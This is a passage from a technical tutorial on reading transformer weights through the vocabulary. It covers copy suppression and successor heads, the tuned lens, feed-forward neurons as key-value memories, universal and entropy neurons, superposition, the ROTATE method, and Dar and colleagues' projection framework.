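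In 42% of the cases in the text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed, which the diagonal does not show. The most suppressed token was then usually a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

To test when the head attends, they used unembedding vectors as queries, for the reason given above:

W_U W_QK MLP_0(W_E).

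For 95.72% of tokens, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row, so a predicted token matches its own earlier occurrence. This does not appear to be an artifact of the head comparing similar vectors from GPT-2's shared matrix. The diagonal entries ranked much lower with effective embeddings on both sides, and other heads did not show the pattern. For the name movers, the best median rank of the diagonal across all the combinations of vectors tried was 561.

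#### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head's direct effect on the logits except the proposed mechanism. They kept output from only the 5% of source tokens that the logit lens ranked highest as predictions (the QK restriction), and from each of those, only the part that lowers the token's own logit (the OV restriction). This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by how far the output probabilities moved from the model's normal ones. No other head in the last three layers scored as high. However, applying only one restriction preserved more than half the effect of many other heads too, so neither is very specific on its own.

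The share also depends on the measure. The mechanism accounted for only 45% when measured by the average absolute change in loss. McDougall and colleagues think this is probably because the head is not very useful to the model in many cases. The mechanism accounted for 73.3% in the percentile of cases with the most extreme change in loss.

The QK part of this experiment used predictions from the running model, and attempts to explain the head's attention through token vectors alone did worse. Computing each token's attention score only from the query's component along that token's unembedding vector recovered 25% of the head's effect. Including related tokens and fitting a scale and an offset for each vocabulary item raised this to 61%, but that result is partly a fit to data.

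The effective embedding was also inexact on the key side. In passages where the head mattered most, keeping only the part of the head's key input that lies along the effective embedding reduced attention to the selected tokens by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median drop was smaller, 0.06, with a vector from a run in which every earlier head could attend only to the current token and the start of the text. This vector includes the processing that all the earlier layers do on a token by itself, so it seems a better stand-in than the first layer's output, but computing it requires running most of the model for each token.

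### Successor heads

Elhage and colleagues' copying test checks whether a head maps tokens to themselves. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) looked for heads that map tokens to the next item in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". It applied the same product used for copy suppression, W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E), to numbers, number words, ordinals, days, months, abbreviations of days and months, and letters.

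A head passes the test for "Monday" if attending to it raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day. A head's successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes, and a successor head is one that scores above one half. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the next. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but GPT-2 large had none.

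This test is easier than the copy suppression test because the right answer has to beat only the other members of its sequence, not the whole vocabulary. The numbers from 1 to 200 make up about two thirds of the basic list, so a head could pass by incrementing numbers alone. Gould and colleagues also report the best heads' scores for each sequence separately, and they tested Roman numerals, which they had left out of the list. Many of the heads, including those in all the Pythia models tested, scored high on Roman numerals too, but the original Llama-7B's did not.

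They also checked that the head does the incrementing, not the first feed-forward layer, whose output the head reads. When they decoded that layer's output into predictions, fewer than 1% were successors. Most were common next words, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday".

To test the Pythia head on real text, they sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens and removed the head's direct effect on the logits. About 38% of the head's loss reduction came from cases where the next token was the successor of a token the head attended to strongly. In other cases, the head helped to complete acronyms, copy tokens or predict a later item in a sequence, and 28.7% of the reduction fitted none of these categories. On each of 64 prompts that required the next number or letter in a list, the head contributed more to the correct token's logit than any other head did.

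Reading the weights correctly identified a head that matters for incrementing, but did not reveal everything the head does. The successor score could not have revealed the acronyms, because it is computed only from pairs of tokens that the researchers listed in advance.

### Why early layers are harder to read

W_U decodes the first feed-forward layer's output for "Sunday" as "morning", so the vector that later heads use to identify the token as "Sunday" is not the vector that predicts "Sunday". Gould and colleagues trained a linear map from the first kind of vector to the second. Applying W_U to the map's output recovered the right token for 97.4% of 1,000 tokens held out from training. The layer's output therefore encodes the token's identity, but in directions that W_U does not map to that token.

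Heads in early layers can write in such directions too. Their output usually serves as input to later components, so it doesn't have to be interpretable through W_U. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a wide residual stream, the embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the others free for communication between layers.

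An early head's table can also suggest the wrong function. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues, and suggest that these heads may delete information to make room in the residual stream. In an expanded OV matrix, such a head could look like one that suppresses a prediction. This may partly explain why *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* found heads with recognizable functions mostly in the middle and upper layers. Early heads may also do things that no list of token pairs covers.

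*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* computed the covariance matrix of the stream vectors at each layer of Pythia 12B to measure how their directions of variation change with depth. Two dimensions with extreme values dominated the matrices from an early layer on. With these removed, the matrices became steadily less similar the further apart the layers were, and they often changed sharply at the last layer, where W_U is applied.

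The logit lens shows the consequences. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it consistently favored some vocabulary items. Its probabilities, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's final probabilities by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

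### Learned translators

The tuned lens corrects for these changes with a learned matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ for each layer ℓ:

TunedLens_ℓ(x) = W_U LayerNorm(A_ℓ x + b_ℓ).

The vector b_ℓ approximates what the remaining layers add on average, and A_ℓ maps the directions used at layer ℓ to those used at the final layer. Training starts with A_ℓ as the identity matrix and adjusts both A_ℓ and b_ℓ to match the lens's probabilities to the model's final ones as closely as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.

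The translator A_ℓ could also be used to read weights, by replacing W_U with W_U A_ℓ in the expanded OV matrix. Suppose a head writes only to coordinate 1, a later layer copies coordinate 1 into coordinate 2, and W_U reads only coordinate 2. The ordinary product is zero, but the product with W_U A_ℓ shows the head's effect if A_ℓ captures the copying step. But if the later layer copies the coordinate only in some texts, a fixed matrix can at best represent an average over texts.

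Fitting doesn't take much compute. It runs for 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 65.5 million tokens in total. In the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ would have 2.56 million entries per layer, while a separate unembedding for each layer would have about 80 million. A translator often works on neighboring layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. A lens can also be reused after the model is trained further. One fitted to LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on the chat model Vicuna 13B as a lens fitted to Vicuna itself.

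The larger drawback is that the reading no longer comes from the model's weights alone. Its quality depends on the text used to fit the translator, and the translator could rely on a direction that correlates with a prediction but that no later layer uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* tested for this by removing from the model's own stream the directions that most influenced the lens. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, which suggests that the lens relies on much of the same information as the model. But the translators learn from whole stream vectors, and a single head's output is only a small part of one, so a translated OV matrix still needs to be checked against what the head does in real text.

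## What feed-forward neurons detect and what they promote

An attention head expands into tables with billions of entries, but a feed-forward neuron has only one vector of input weights and one of output weights, so each side expands into a single list of token scores. Write w_in for the neuron's row of W_in, w_out for its column of W_out and b for its bias. The neuron computes an activation

a = σ(w_in · x + b)

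and adds the vector a w_out to the stream. The input weights act as a detector, because the activation is large only when x points far enough along w_in. The output weights determine what the neuron writes, and the activation determines how much of it.

### Token scores for each side

Elhage and colleagues expand the input side for a model with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer. Leaving out normalization and biases, the inputs of all the neurons at position i are

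W_in x_i = W_in W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_in W_OV^h W_E) t_j.

Each row of W_in W_E lists one neuron's scores for every possible current token, and each row of W_in W_OV^h W_E lists a neuron's scores for the tokens that head h can attend to.

Suppose a neuron has a bias of −4 and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The present token "York" adds 2 to the neuron's input, and "New" adds 3 if a previous-token head attends to it:

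| Text | Present token | Through the head | Bias | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New York" | 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| "the York" | 2 | 0 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| "New idea" | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron detects the pair "New York". The two lists of token scores show that "York" and "New" both excite it, but the reader also needs the bias to see that neither token alone is enough to activate it. Elhage and colleagues compare such a neuron to one in an image network, whose weights are arranged by relative position in the image. In a transformer, the weights are arranged by attention head instead.

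On the output side, each column of W_U W_out gives one neuron's effect on every logit per unit of activation. If the entry for "City" is 4, the neuron in the example raises that logit by 4 after "New York" and doesn't change it in the other two texts. Setting aside the final normalization, this is a neuron's whole effect on the logits only in the last feed-forward layer.

### Why one product cannot cover the layer

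Because the activation function σ is nonlinear, we have to read feed-forward neurons one at a time and keep each neuron's detector separate from its writer. If σ were the identity function, we could multiply everything into one matrix, W_U W_out W_in W_E, and read it like an expanded OV matrix. With a nonlinear σ, this product can be badly wrong. For example, suppose two neurons without biases have the same output weights v and opposite input weights, w and −w. Together they contribute v w^T − v w^T = 0 to the product W_out W_in. But with a ReLU, one of them fires whenever w · x is not zero, and the pair writes |w · x| v, which the product omits.

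Many recent models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use gated layers, which give each neuron a second input vector. The activation is then

a = σ(w_gate · x) (w_in · x).

The first factor is mostly positive and controls whether the neuron fires. The second can have either sign, so the activation can be negative, which reverses the neuron's effect on each token's logit. If W_U w_out is 3 for "until" and −3 for "after", an activation of 2 adds 6 to the logit of "until", and an activation of −2 adds 6 to the logit of "after". Interpreting a gated neuron therefore requires reading both ends of its output list. In GPT-2 the top end matters most, because its activation function, GELU, never falls below about −0.17.

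### Keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron's input weights as a key that matches patterns in the text, and its output weights as the value the layer retrieves when the key matches. (An attention head's keys and values are different vectors.) The model they studied has 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia articles.

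"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" interpreted the keys of 10 neurons per layer by finding the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of a neuron's passages. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, with an average of 3.6, and 65% to 80% of the passages fitted a pattern. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as a shared last word, while shared topics or meanings were more common from layer 10 on. The exact counts are uncertain because only one person annotated each neuron, and people can often find some pattern in 25 passages.

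Geva and colleagues multiplied only the values by the unembedding. They then compared each value's top token with the word that followed the passage that most activated the neuron's key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, the share of matches rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Dar and colleagues later projected the keys as well as the values.

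Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, because a value that always promoted "the" would also match the next word far more often than the 0.0004% expected by chance. Individual neurons provide better evidence. The top token of one value in layer 15 is "part", and 92% of the 50 passages that most activated its key continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". But such cases were uncommon. Of the 100 values that gave their top token the highest probability, 54 had a top token that did not match the next word in any of their 50 passages.

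A single neuron's value vector is a poor guide to the output of the whole layer. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons.

### Concepts in the vocabulary

A better match with the next word may be too much to ask if neurons promote groups of related words. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested this idea on the same model and on the smallest GPT-2. When a neuron adds a w_out to the stream, the probability of a token with unembedding vector u changes in proportion to

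exp(a u · w_out),

before the softmax rescales all the probabilities. The score u · w_out is the same for every text, so it gives a fixed ranking of the vocabulary. The activation a depends on the text and sets the strength of the effect.

Graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens of 10 neurons per layer and marked any concept that at least four tokens shared. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". As a control, the students did the same for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones:

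| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| output weights of single neurons | 55.1% | 37% |
| random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| output of the whole layer, without function words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The control matters because people looking for meaning seem to find some even in random vectors. In GPT-2, much of the difference came from concepts based on meaning, which covered 24.9% of the tokens for real neurons and 4% for random vectors. The low scores for whole layers suggest that adding up many neurons hides the concepts each one promotes. Geva and colleagues think their figures are underestimates because the task is hard. Annotating one neuron took 8.5 minutes on average, and many tokens are rare words or word fragments.

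They also studied how a token reaches the top of the ranking as the model runs. In a larger, 24-layer GPT-2, they took the 10 neurons per layer with the longest output vectors and recorded how much each changed the token's logit. When a feed-forward layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stayed, the highest of the 10 scores averaged 8.5 and the lowest −4.9. When a layer removed a token from first place, the corresponding averages for that token were 4.0 and −3.6, and the mean score was close to zero. Geva and colleagues conclude that tokens rise because a few neurons push them up strongly, and fall mainly because other tokens overtake them. In the last two layers, however, some neurons also strongly lowered the leading token's logit. The scores are raw logit changes, so they may include a constant that a neuron adds to every token, which has no effect on the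 probabilities.

Geva and colleagues used the lists of top output tokens to choose neurons for an intervention. In less than five minutes, they picked 10 neurons that promote words like "safe" and "thank". They then fixed the activations of these neurons at 3 while GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, although the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten neurons chosen with an automatic toxicity grader lowered the share only to 52.7%. The experiment shows that the lists predict the effect of switching a neuron on, but it doesn't show when the neurons would fire without the intervention.

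### Recognizing neurons by the shape of their output

Reading a neuron's top thirty tokens takes a person's time and covers only a tiny part of the list of 50,257. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) instead uses statistics of the whole list, W_U w_out, to sort neurons by function.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" searched five copies of GPT-2, trained from different random starting points, for neurons that respond to the same text in every copy, on the hypothesis that these would be the easiest to interpret. For each neuron in one copy, the study found the most similar neuron in each other copy by correlating activations over 100 million tokens. It then subtracted a baseline, the best correlation after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons within each layer. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) exceeded this baseline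 by more than 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, at 1.26%, and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%.

Most of these universal neurons had clear interpretations. Many in the first two layers fire only for one word or word fragment, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses them to extend the token's embedding. This fits the finding that later heads read a token better from the first feed-forward layer's output than from the raw embedding. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2 (2025)* followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at the next stage. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

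In the later layers, almost all the universal neurons fell into three groups. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a small set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide most of the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the logits of the others.

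Two statistics separate these groups. For token scores z with mean μ and standard deviation s, the skew is the average of ((z − μ)/s)^3, and the kurtosis is the average of ((z − μ)/s)^4, minus 3 so that a normal distribution gets zero. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to the average. The sign of the skew shows whether the extreme scores are mostly high or low. Idealized neurons with a vocabulary of 50,000 would give:

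| Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for 50 tokens, 0 for the rest (prediction) | 0.001 | 31.6 | 995 |
| −1 for 50 tokens, 0 for the rest (suppression) | 0.001 | −31.6 | 995 |
| 1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half (partition) | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Gurnee and colleagues calculated these statistics for every neuron in five GPT-2 medium models. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the model on, until suppression neurons largely replaced them at the very end. The pattern was similar in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so it doesn't come from GPT-2's use of one matrix for embedding and unembedding. The last layers therefore build predictions by suppressing tokens as well as promoting them, which corrects the earlier account by Geva and colleagues.

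A reader could easily misjudge when a suppression neuron fires from its output list. One neuron that lowers the logits of years fired far more often when the next token was a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they keep the model from being too confident.

#### Neurons with an empty output list

Some influential neurons hardly affect any token directly. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had unusually large weights, but its list W_U w_out had the lowest variance of any neuron in the model. It writes almost entirely in directions that W_U maps to nearly zero. Its output still makes the stream vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the differences between logits shrink. Between two tokens with logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. If the divisor doubles, the logits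 become 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%.

When Gurnee and colleagues fixed this neuron at high activations, the model's predictions did become less certain, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. They call it an entropy neuron. Another neuron, which writes in nearly the opposite direction, made the predictions more certain. The experiment forced the activations to chosen values, so it doesn't establish that the model normally uses these neurons to express uncertainty.

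Other neurons act through attention. Heads often attend to the start of the text when they have no useful output to add. In GPT-2 medium, the median head writes a vector about 19 times shorter when it attends there than when it attends to other tokens. A neuron can therefore switch off a later head by writing a vector that makes the head's query match the start marker's key, k. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons by computing w_out^T W_Q^T k. They confirmed several by removing the neuron's output from the head's input, which reduced attention to the start marker and made the head write a longer vector. This method also reads the weights, but it compares a neuron with a head, so a list of tokens would not show the effect.

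### Neurons that mix several concepts

Universal neurons are a small minority, and most others are harder to read. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 finding it much harder to form hypotheses about neurons than about attention heads. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to short phrases with similar meanings. The typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Its top tokens may come from several concepts, or only from the strongest one.

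The leading proposed cause is superposition. A model may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do so by giving each concept a combination of neurons, provided that few concepts are present at once. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| years | 1 | 0 |
| colors | 0 | 1 |
| animals | 1 | 1 |

A later layer can recover each concept with a ReLU: years from ReLU(n_1 − n_2), colors from ReLU(n_2 − n_1), and animals from ReLU(n_1 + n_2 − 1). But neuron 1 responds to both years and animals, so no single concept describes it. The code also fails when years and colors occur together, because the activations are then the same as for animals. If this happens rarely, a model may gain more from representing the third concept than it loses from the errors.

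The residual stream is even shorter of room. Halfway through a 50-layer model, it has received output from about 100 times as many neurons as it has coordinates. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2023 that other researchers had proposed alternatives to superposition, so this explanation of mixed neurons remains a hypothesis.

One response is to look for units other than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to write activations as sums of a few directions from a large set, and a transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for a whole feed-forward layer. Both must be trained on activations from large amounts of text. It isn't settled how much clearer the learned directions are than ordinary neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that they are only slightly easier to interpret.

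### Splitting a neuron without running the model

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method meant to separate a neuron's concepts using only its weights and the unembedding. It searches for vectors that stay close to the neuron's weight vector but have a higher kurtosis when projected onto the vocabulary.

The method assumes that high kurtosis is a sign of a single concept. A test of this assumption compared neurons from Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier work had linked to one concept each with random neurons in the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama and 95% of those in OLMo. In a later OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early on, mostly in the middle and final layers, so high kurtosis is learned. However,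 a high value doesn't guarantee that the extreme tokens belong together.

#### The search

Let w be one of a neuron's weight vectors and R a matrix that preserves lengths. ROTATE chooses R so that v = R w minimizes

−λ log(1 + Kurt(W_U v)) + 1 − cos(v, w).

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalizes moving away from w, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. At λ = 0.3, one of the values Avrahamy and colleagues tried, raising the kurtosis from 9 to 99 offsets a drop of about 0.69 in the cosine. A vector can therefore move far from w if its tokens become distinctive enough.

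Learning a full matrix for a stream with thousands of coordinates would take millions of numbers. ROTATE instead uses a Householder reflection,

R = I − 2 h h^T / ‖h‖²,

which mirrors a vector in the plane at right angles to h. Only h has to be learned. For example, h = (0.2, −0.6) sends w = (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). Strictly, this is a reflection and not a rotation, but one reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so nothing is lost. Using two reflections, which make a true rotation, gave almost the same results.

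The search finds one vector, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel. Repeating the search from other random starting points mostly finds the same one. After each round, ROTATE masks the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, so they no longer count toward the kurtosis and the next round has to find other tokens. It also masks some badly trained tokens from the start, since their extreme embeddings would otherwise attract the search. Subtracting each channel from w, a common alternative to masking, worked less well.

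Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds for each weight vector w. The channels together reproduced the direction of w with a cosine above 0.95, but this is weak evidence that they are its natural parts. If 50 equally long vectors each have a cosine of 0.4 with w and otherwise point in unrelated directions, their sum also has a cosine of 0.95 with w. Four runs from different starting points found similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs, which is more informative.

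The channels contain tokens that a plain projection of w would not reveal. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of a channel's top 50 tokens were outside the top 200 for w, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Because that median is near the middle of the list, a typical one of these tokens has a roughly average score for w, so its high score for the channel must come mostly from what the reflection added. Tests of the neuron's behavior are therefore needed to establish whether the channels describe it.

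#### A gated neuron in Gemma

Channels can add information about a gated neuron, such as neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it. One channel of its w_gate has "until" as its top token, and another has "negative". Channels of w_in have the same two themes. In "Still, it wasn't until 1817", the gate is open but the residual stream has a negative dot product with w_in, so the activation is negative, at −4.53. In code that compares and subtracts numbers, the gate value and the dot product are both positive, so the activation is positive.

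Through the output channels, a positive activation promotes "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and closing code brackets. A negative activation reverses the output and promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting", which a single list of top tokens would miss.

ROTATE also projects the input vectors w_gate and w_in through W_U. In Gemma, this is the same as using the embeddings, because W_U is the transpose of the embedding matrix. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has separate matrices, so Avrahamy and colleagues concentrated on middle and late layers, where they expected the residual stream to match W_U best.

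#### Tests that use text

The search needs no text, but for the evaluation Avrahamy and colleagues ran the models on 2 million tokens and recorded the stream vectors and activations. A language model then described each channel from its top 50 tokens and from passages that matched it strongly, so the descriptions don't come from the weights alone.

The faithfulness test measured whether a description predicts what activates the neuron. A language model wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't, and a channel passed if the texts that fit activated the neuron significantly more. The completeness test started from text that strongly activates the neuron and selected the channel that best matched the stream vector. A language model then had to pick that channel's description from five, four of which came from other neurons.

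For comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues took the directions of existing sparse autoencoders that aligned best with the neuron's weights. They described these directions in two ways, one of them the same as for the channels. The table gives average scores for 100 neurons per layer, with the better of the two autoencoder results:

| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Autoencoder | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | Autoencoder | Random |
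|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did better in every case, although more than half of its Gemma channels failed the faithfulness test. The comparison with autoencoders is also uneven. The autoencoders were trained on the residual stream, not to split neurons, and each neuron got 15 autoencoder directions but 50 ROTATE channels. The extra candidates could make it easier for ROTATE to find a good match in the completeness test.

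Avrahamy and colleagues tested two other baselines on a small number of Gemma neurons, and neither did better than chance. The first splits the ordinary projection of w into groups of 50 tokens, starting from the top, and treats each group as a channel. It scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.04 for completeness. These scores cover the later groups as well, so they don't mean that a neuron's first 50 tokens are useless. The second, FastICA, is a standard method that also looks for directions with high kurtosis, here among the embeddings most and least similar to w. It scored 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.18 for completeness.

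#### Removing single channels

If a channel is a real part of the neuron, removing it should disable one response and leave the others intact. Avrahamy and colleagues subtracted one channel at a time from w_gate, using w − (w · v) v, where v has length one. The neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on texts that best matched the removed channel and stayed close to its original value on texts that matched other channels. Part of this difference follows from the definition of the best-matching channel as the one with the largest dot product with the stream vector, since the subtraction removes an amount proportional to that product. But the definition doesn't guarantee that removing one of 50 channels would stop nearly the whole response.

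Output channels need a different test, since a neuron writes all of them whenever it fires. Avrahamy and colleagues took a prompt that asks the model to repeat words, replaced a token's vector with a scaled-up copy of w_out, and counted how often the model produced the top 50 tokens of one channel. Removing that channel from w_out lowered the count by 87% to 90%, and removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average. The test requires running the model, but not a collection of texts. Because it treats w_out as an input token, it shows what the model can decode from w_out more directly than what the neuron contributes to an ordinary prediction.

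Finally, they combined the channel descriptions into one description per neuron and compared it with descriptions from two other methods, using 150 Llama neurons and a language model as judge. The first method used the texts that activate a neuron most, and the second also used the top tokens of the neuron's input weights. Against the first, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of comparisons on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. Against the second, it was nearly tied on the 100 strongest texts and did better on weaker ones. Descriptions based only on the texts that activate a neuron most seem to miss some of what it detects at moderate activations, and the weights can help identify what is missing.

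## Projecting every parameter into the vocabulary: Dar et al.

The readings so far use one product for what a head writes, another for its attention scores, and one each for a neuron's input and output weights. Dar and colleagues derived all four from the idea that a stream vector can be converted into a list of token scores without losing information. Any product of a weight with a stream vector can then be rewritten as a product of two such lists. They applied this mainly to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, a 1,024-coordinate stream and about 345 million parameters.

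### Inserting the vocabulary into a dot product

GPT-2's unembedding is W_E^T, so the logit lens turns a stream vector x into the scores x̂ = W_E^T x. Going back from the scores to x requires a right inverse of W_E, which is a matrix P such that W_E P = I. Then

P^T x̂ = P^T W_E^T x = (W_E P)^T x = x.

Such a matrix exists if the vocabulary is at least as large as the stream and the rows of W_E are linearly independent.

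A neuron's input weights enter the computation through the dot product w_in · x. Replacing x by P^T x̂ gives

w_in · x = w_in · (P^T x̂) = (P w_in) · x̂.

Both P w_in and x̂ have one entry per vocabulary item. The neuron's input is therefore a sum over tokens, in which each token contributes its score in the stream times its score in the neuron. The same substitution on both sides of an attention score gives

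x_i^T W_QK x_j = x̂_i^T (P W_QK P^T) x̂_j,

and for the output of a head, projected to the vocabulary, it gives

W_E^T W_OV x_j = (W_E^T W_OV P^T) x̂_j.

The matrices in brackets have one row and one column per vocabulary item, like the expanded QK and OV matrices.

| Parameter | Exact projection | Projection used in practice |
|---|---|---|
| output weights of a neuron | W_E^T w_out | W_E^T w_out |
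| input weights of a neuron | P w_in | W_E^T w_in |
| QK matrix | P W_QK P^T | W_E^T W_QK W_E |
| OV matrix | W_E^T W_OV P^T | W_E^T W_OV W_E |
| column o of W_O | W_E^T o | W_E^T o |
| row r of W_Q, W_K or W_V | P r | W_E^T r |

The last column replaces P with W_E^T, for reasons explained below. In GPT-2, this turns the projections of the QK and OV matrices into the expanded matrices of Elhage and colleagues. The argument for using them in any layer is new. Elhage and colleagues needed the head to read raw embeddings, but the identities above hold for every stream vector x.

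They also hold for every W_E with independent rows, including one filled with random numbers, whose token scores would be meaningless. The derivation therefore can't show that the scores are readable. Dar and colleagues assume that x̂ is meaningful at every depth, as in the logit lens, and look to experiments for support. They published the work at ACL in July 2023. In the abstract on the conference's website, they call it a "theoretical analysis", while another version of the abstract has "conceptual framework", which seems more accurate.

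The derivation leaves out biases and LayerNorm, on the grounds that normalization changes only a vector's length. This ignores LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned gains, which can also change the vector's direction. The derivation also requires the final step from the stream to the logits to be linear. This is true of GPT-2 but not of BERT, a model that predicts missing words and has an extra nonlinear layer before its unembedding.

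### Splitting a head into pairs of vectors

A head's expanded matrix has too many entries to read in full, so Dar and colleagues also split each head into parts small enough to read as lists. Heads in GPT-2 medium have 64 internal coordinates. Write v_c for row c of W_V, turned into a column vector, and o_c for column c of W_O. Then

W_OV = W_O W_V = Σ_c o_c v_c^T,

which is a sum of 64 matrices of rank one. Similarly, W_QK = Σ_c q_c k_c^T, where q_c and k_c are rows of W_Q and W_K. They call these vectors subheads.

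A pair (v_c, o_c) works like a neuron without an activation function. It takes the dot product of v_c with the attention-weighted average of the stream vectors, then adds o_c, multiplied by the result, to the stream. Projecting v_c into the vocabulary gives the tokens the pair responds to, and projecting o_c gives the tokens it promotes.

Unlike neurons, however, subheads depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, because one can rotate a head's internal coordinates without changing what the head does. Suppose a head has two pairs, one linking months to months and the other linking sports to sports. Rotating the two coordinates by 45 degrees gives the pairs

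(v_1 + v_2)/√2, (o_1 + o_2)/√2 and (v_1 − v_2)/√2, (o_1 − o_2)/√2.

Their rank-one matrices add up to the same W_OV, but each pair now mixes months with sports. Reversing the signs of both vectors in a pair also leaves the head unchanged but swaps the top and bottom of both lists. A head can therefore have a clear function even if its subheads are unreadable, though a readable subhead may still be informative.

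### Why the transpose replaces the inverse

Because there are far more tokens than coordinates, W_E has infinitely many right inverses, and they can rank the tokens differently. The standard choice is the pseudo-inverse, P = W_E^T (W_E W_E^T)^(−1). Dar and colleagues instead use the transpose, W_E^T. The transpose would be a right inverse, up to a constant factor, if the embeddings were spread equally in all directions, but earlier research had found that they are not.

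Their reason is that nobody reads a list of 50,257 scores. People look at the top k tokens, so those tokens have to represent the vector well on their own. An example with four tokens shows how an exact inverse can fail this test. Let the vector be y = (2, 1):

| Token | Embedding | Score with the transpose | Score with the pseudo-inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.33 |
| "dog" | (−3, 0) | −6 | −0.33 |
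| "the" | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| "of" | (0, −1) | −1 | −0.5 |

If we multiply each embedding by its pseudo-inverse score and add up all four, we get (2, 1) back exactly. But if we keep only the top token, we get "the", whose embedding has a cosine of 0.45 with y. This is because the pseudo-inverse divides the first coordinate by 18 and the second by 2, to compensate for the longer embeddings along the first, and this makes y's smaller coordinate the larger one. The transpose puts "cat" first, with a cosine of 0.89. It is less accurate when we use all four tokens, because the embeddings multiplied by their transpose scores add up to (36, 2), whose cosine with y is 0.92 instead of 1.

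The transpose doesn't always give the better top token. For the vector (1, 2), it still ranks "cat" first because that token has a long embedding, although "the" is closer in direction. The pseudo-inverse ranks "the" first. Which method works better in a real model depends on the model's embeddings and the vectors being read.

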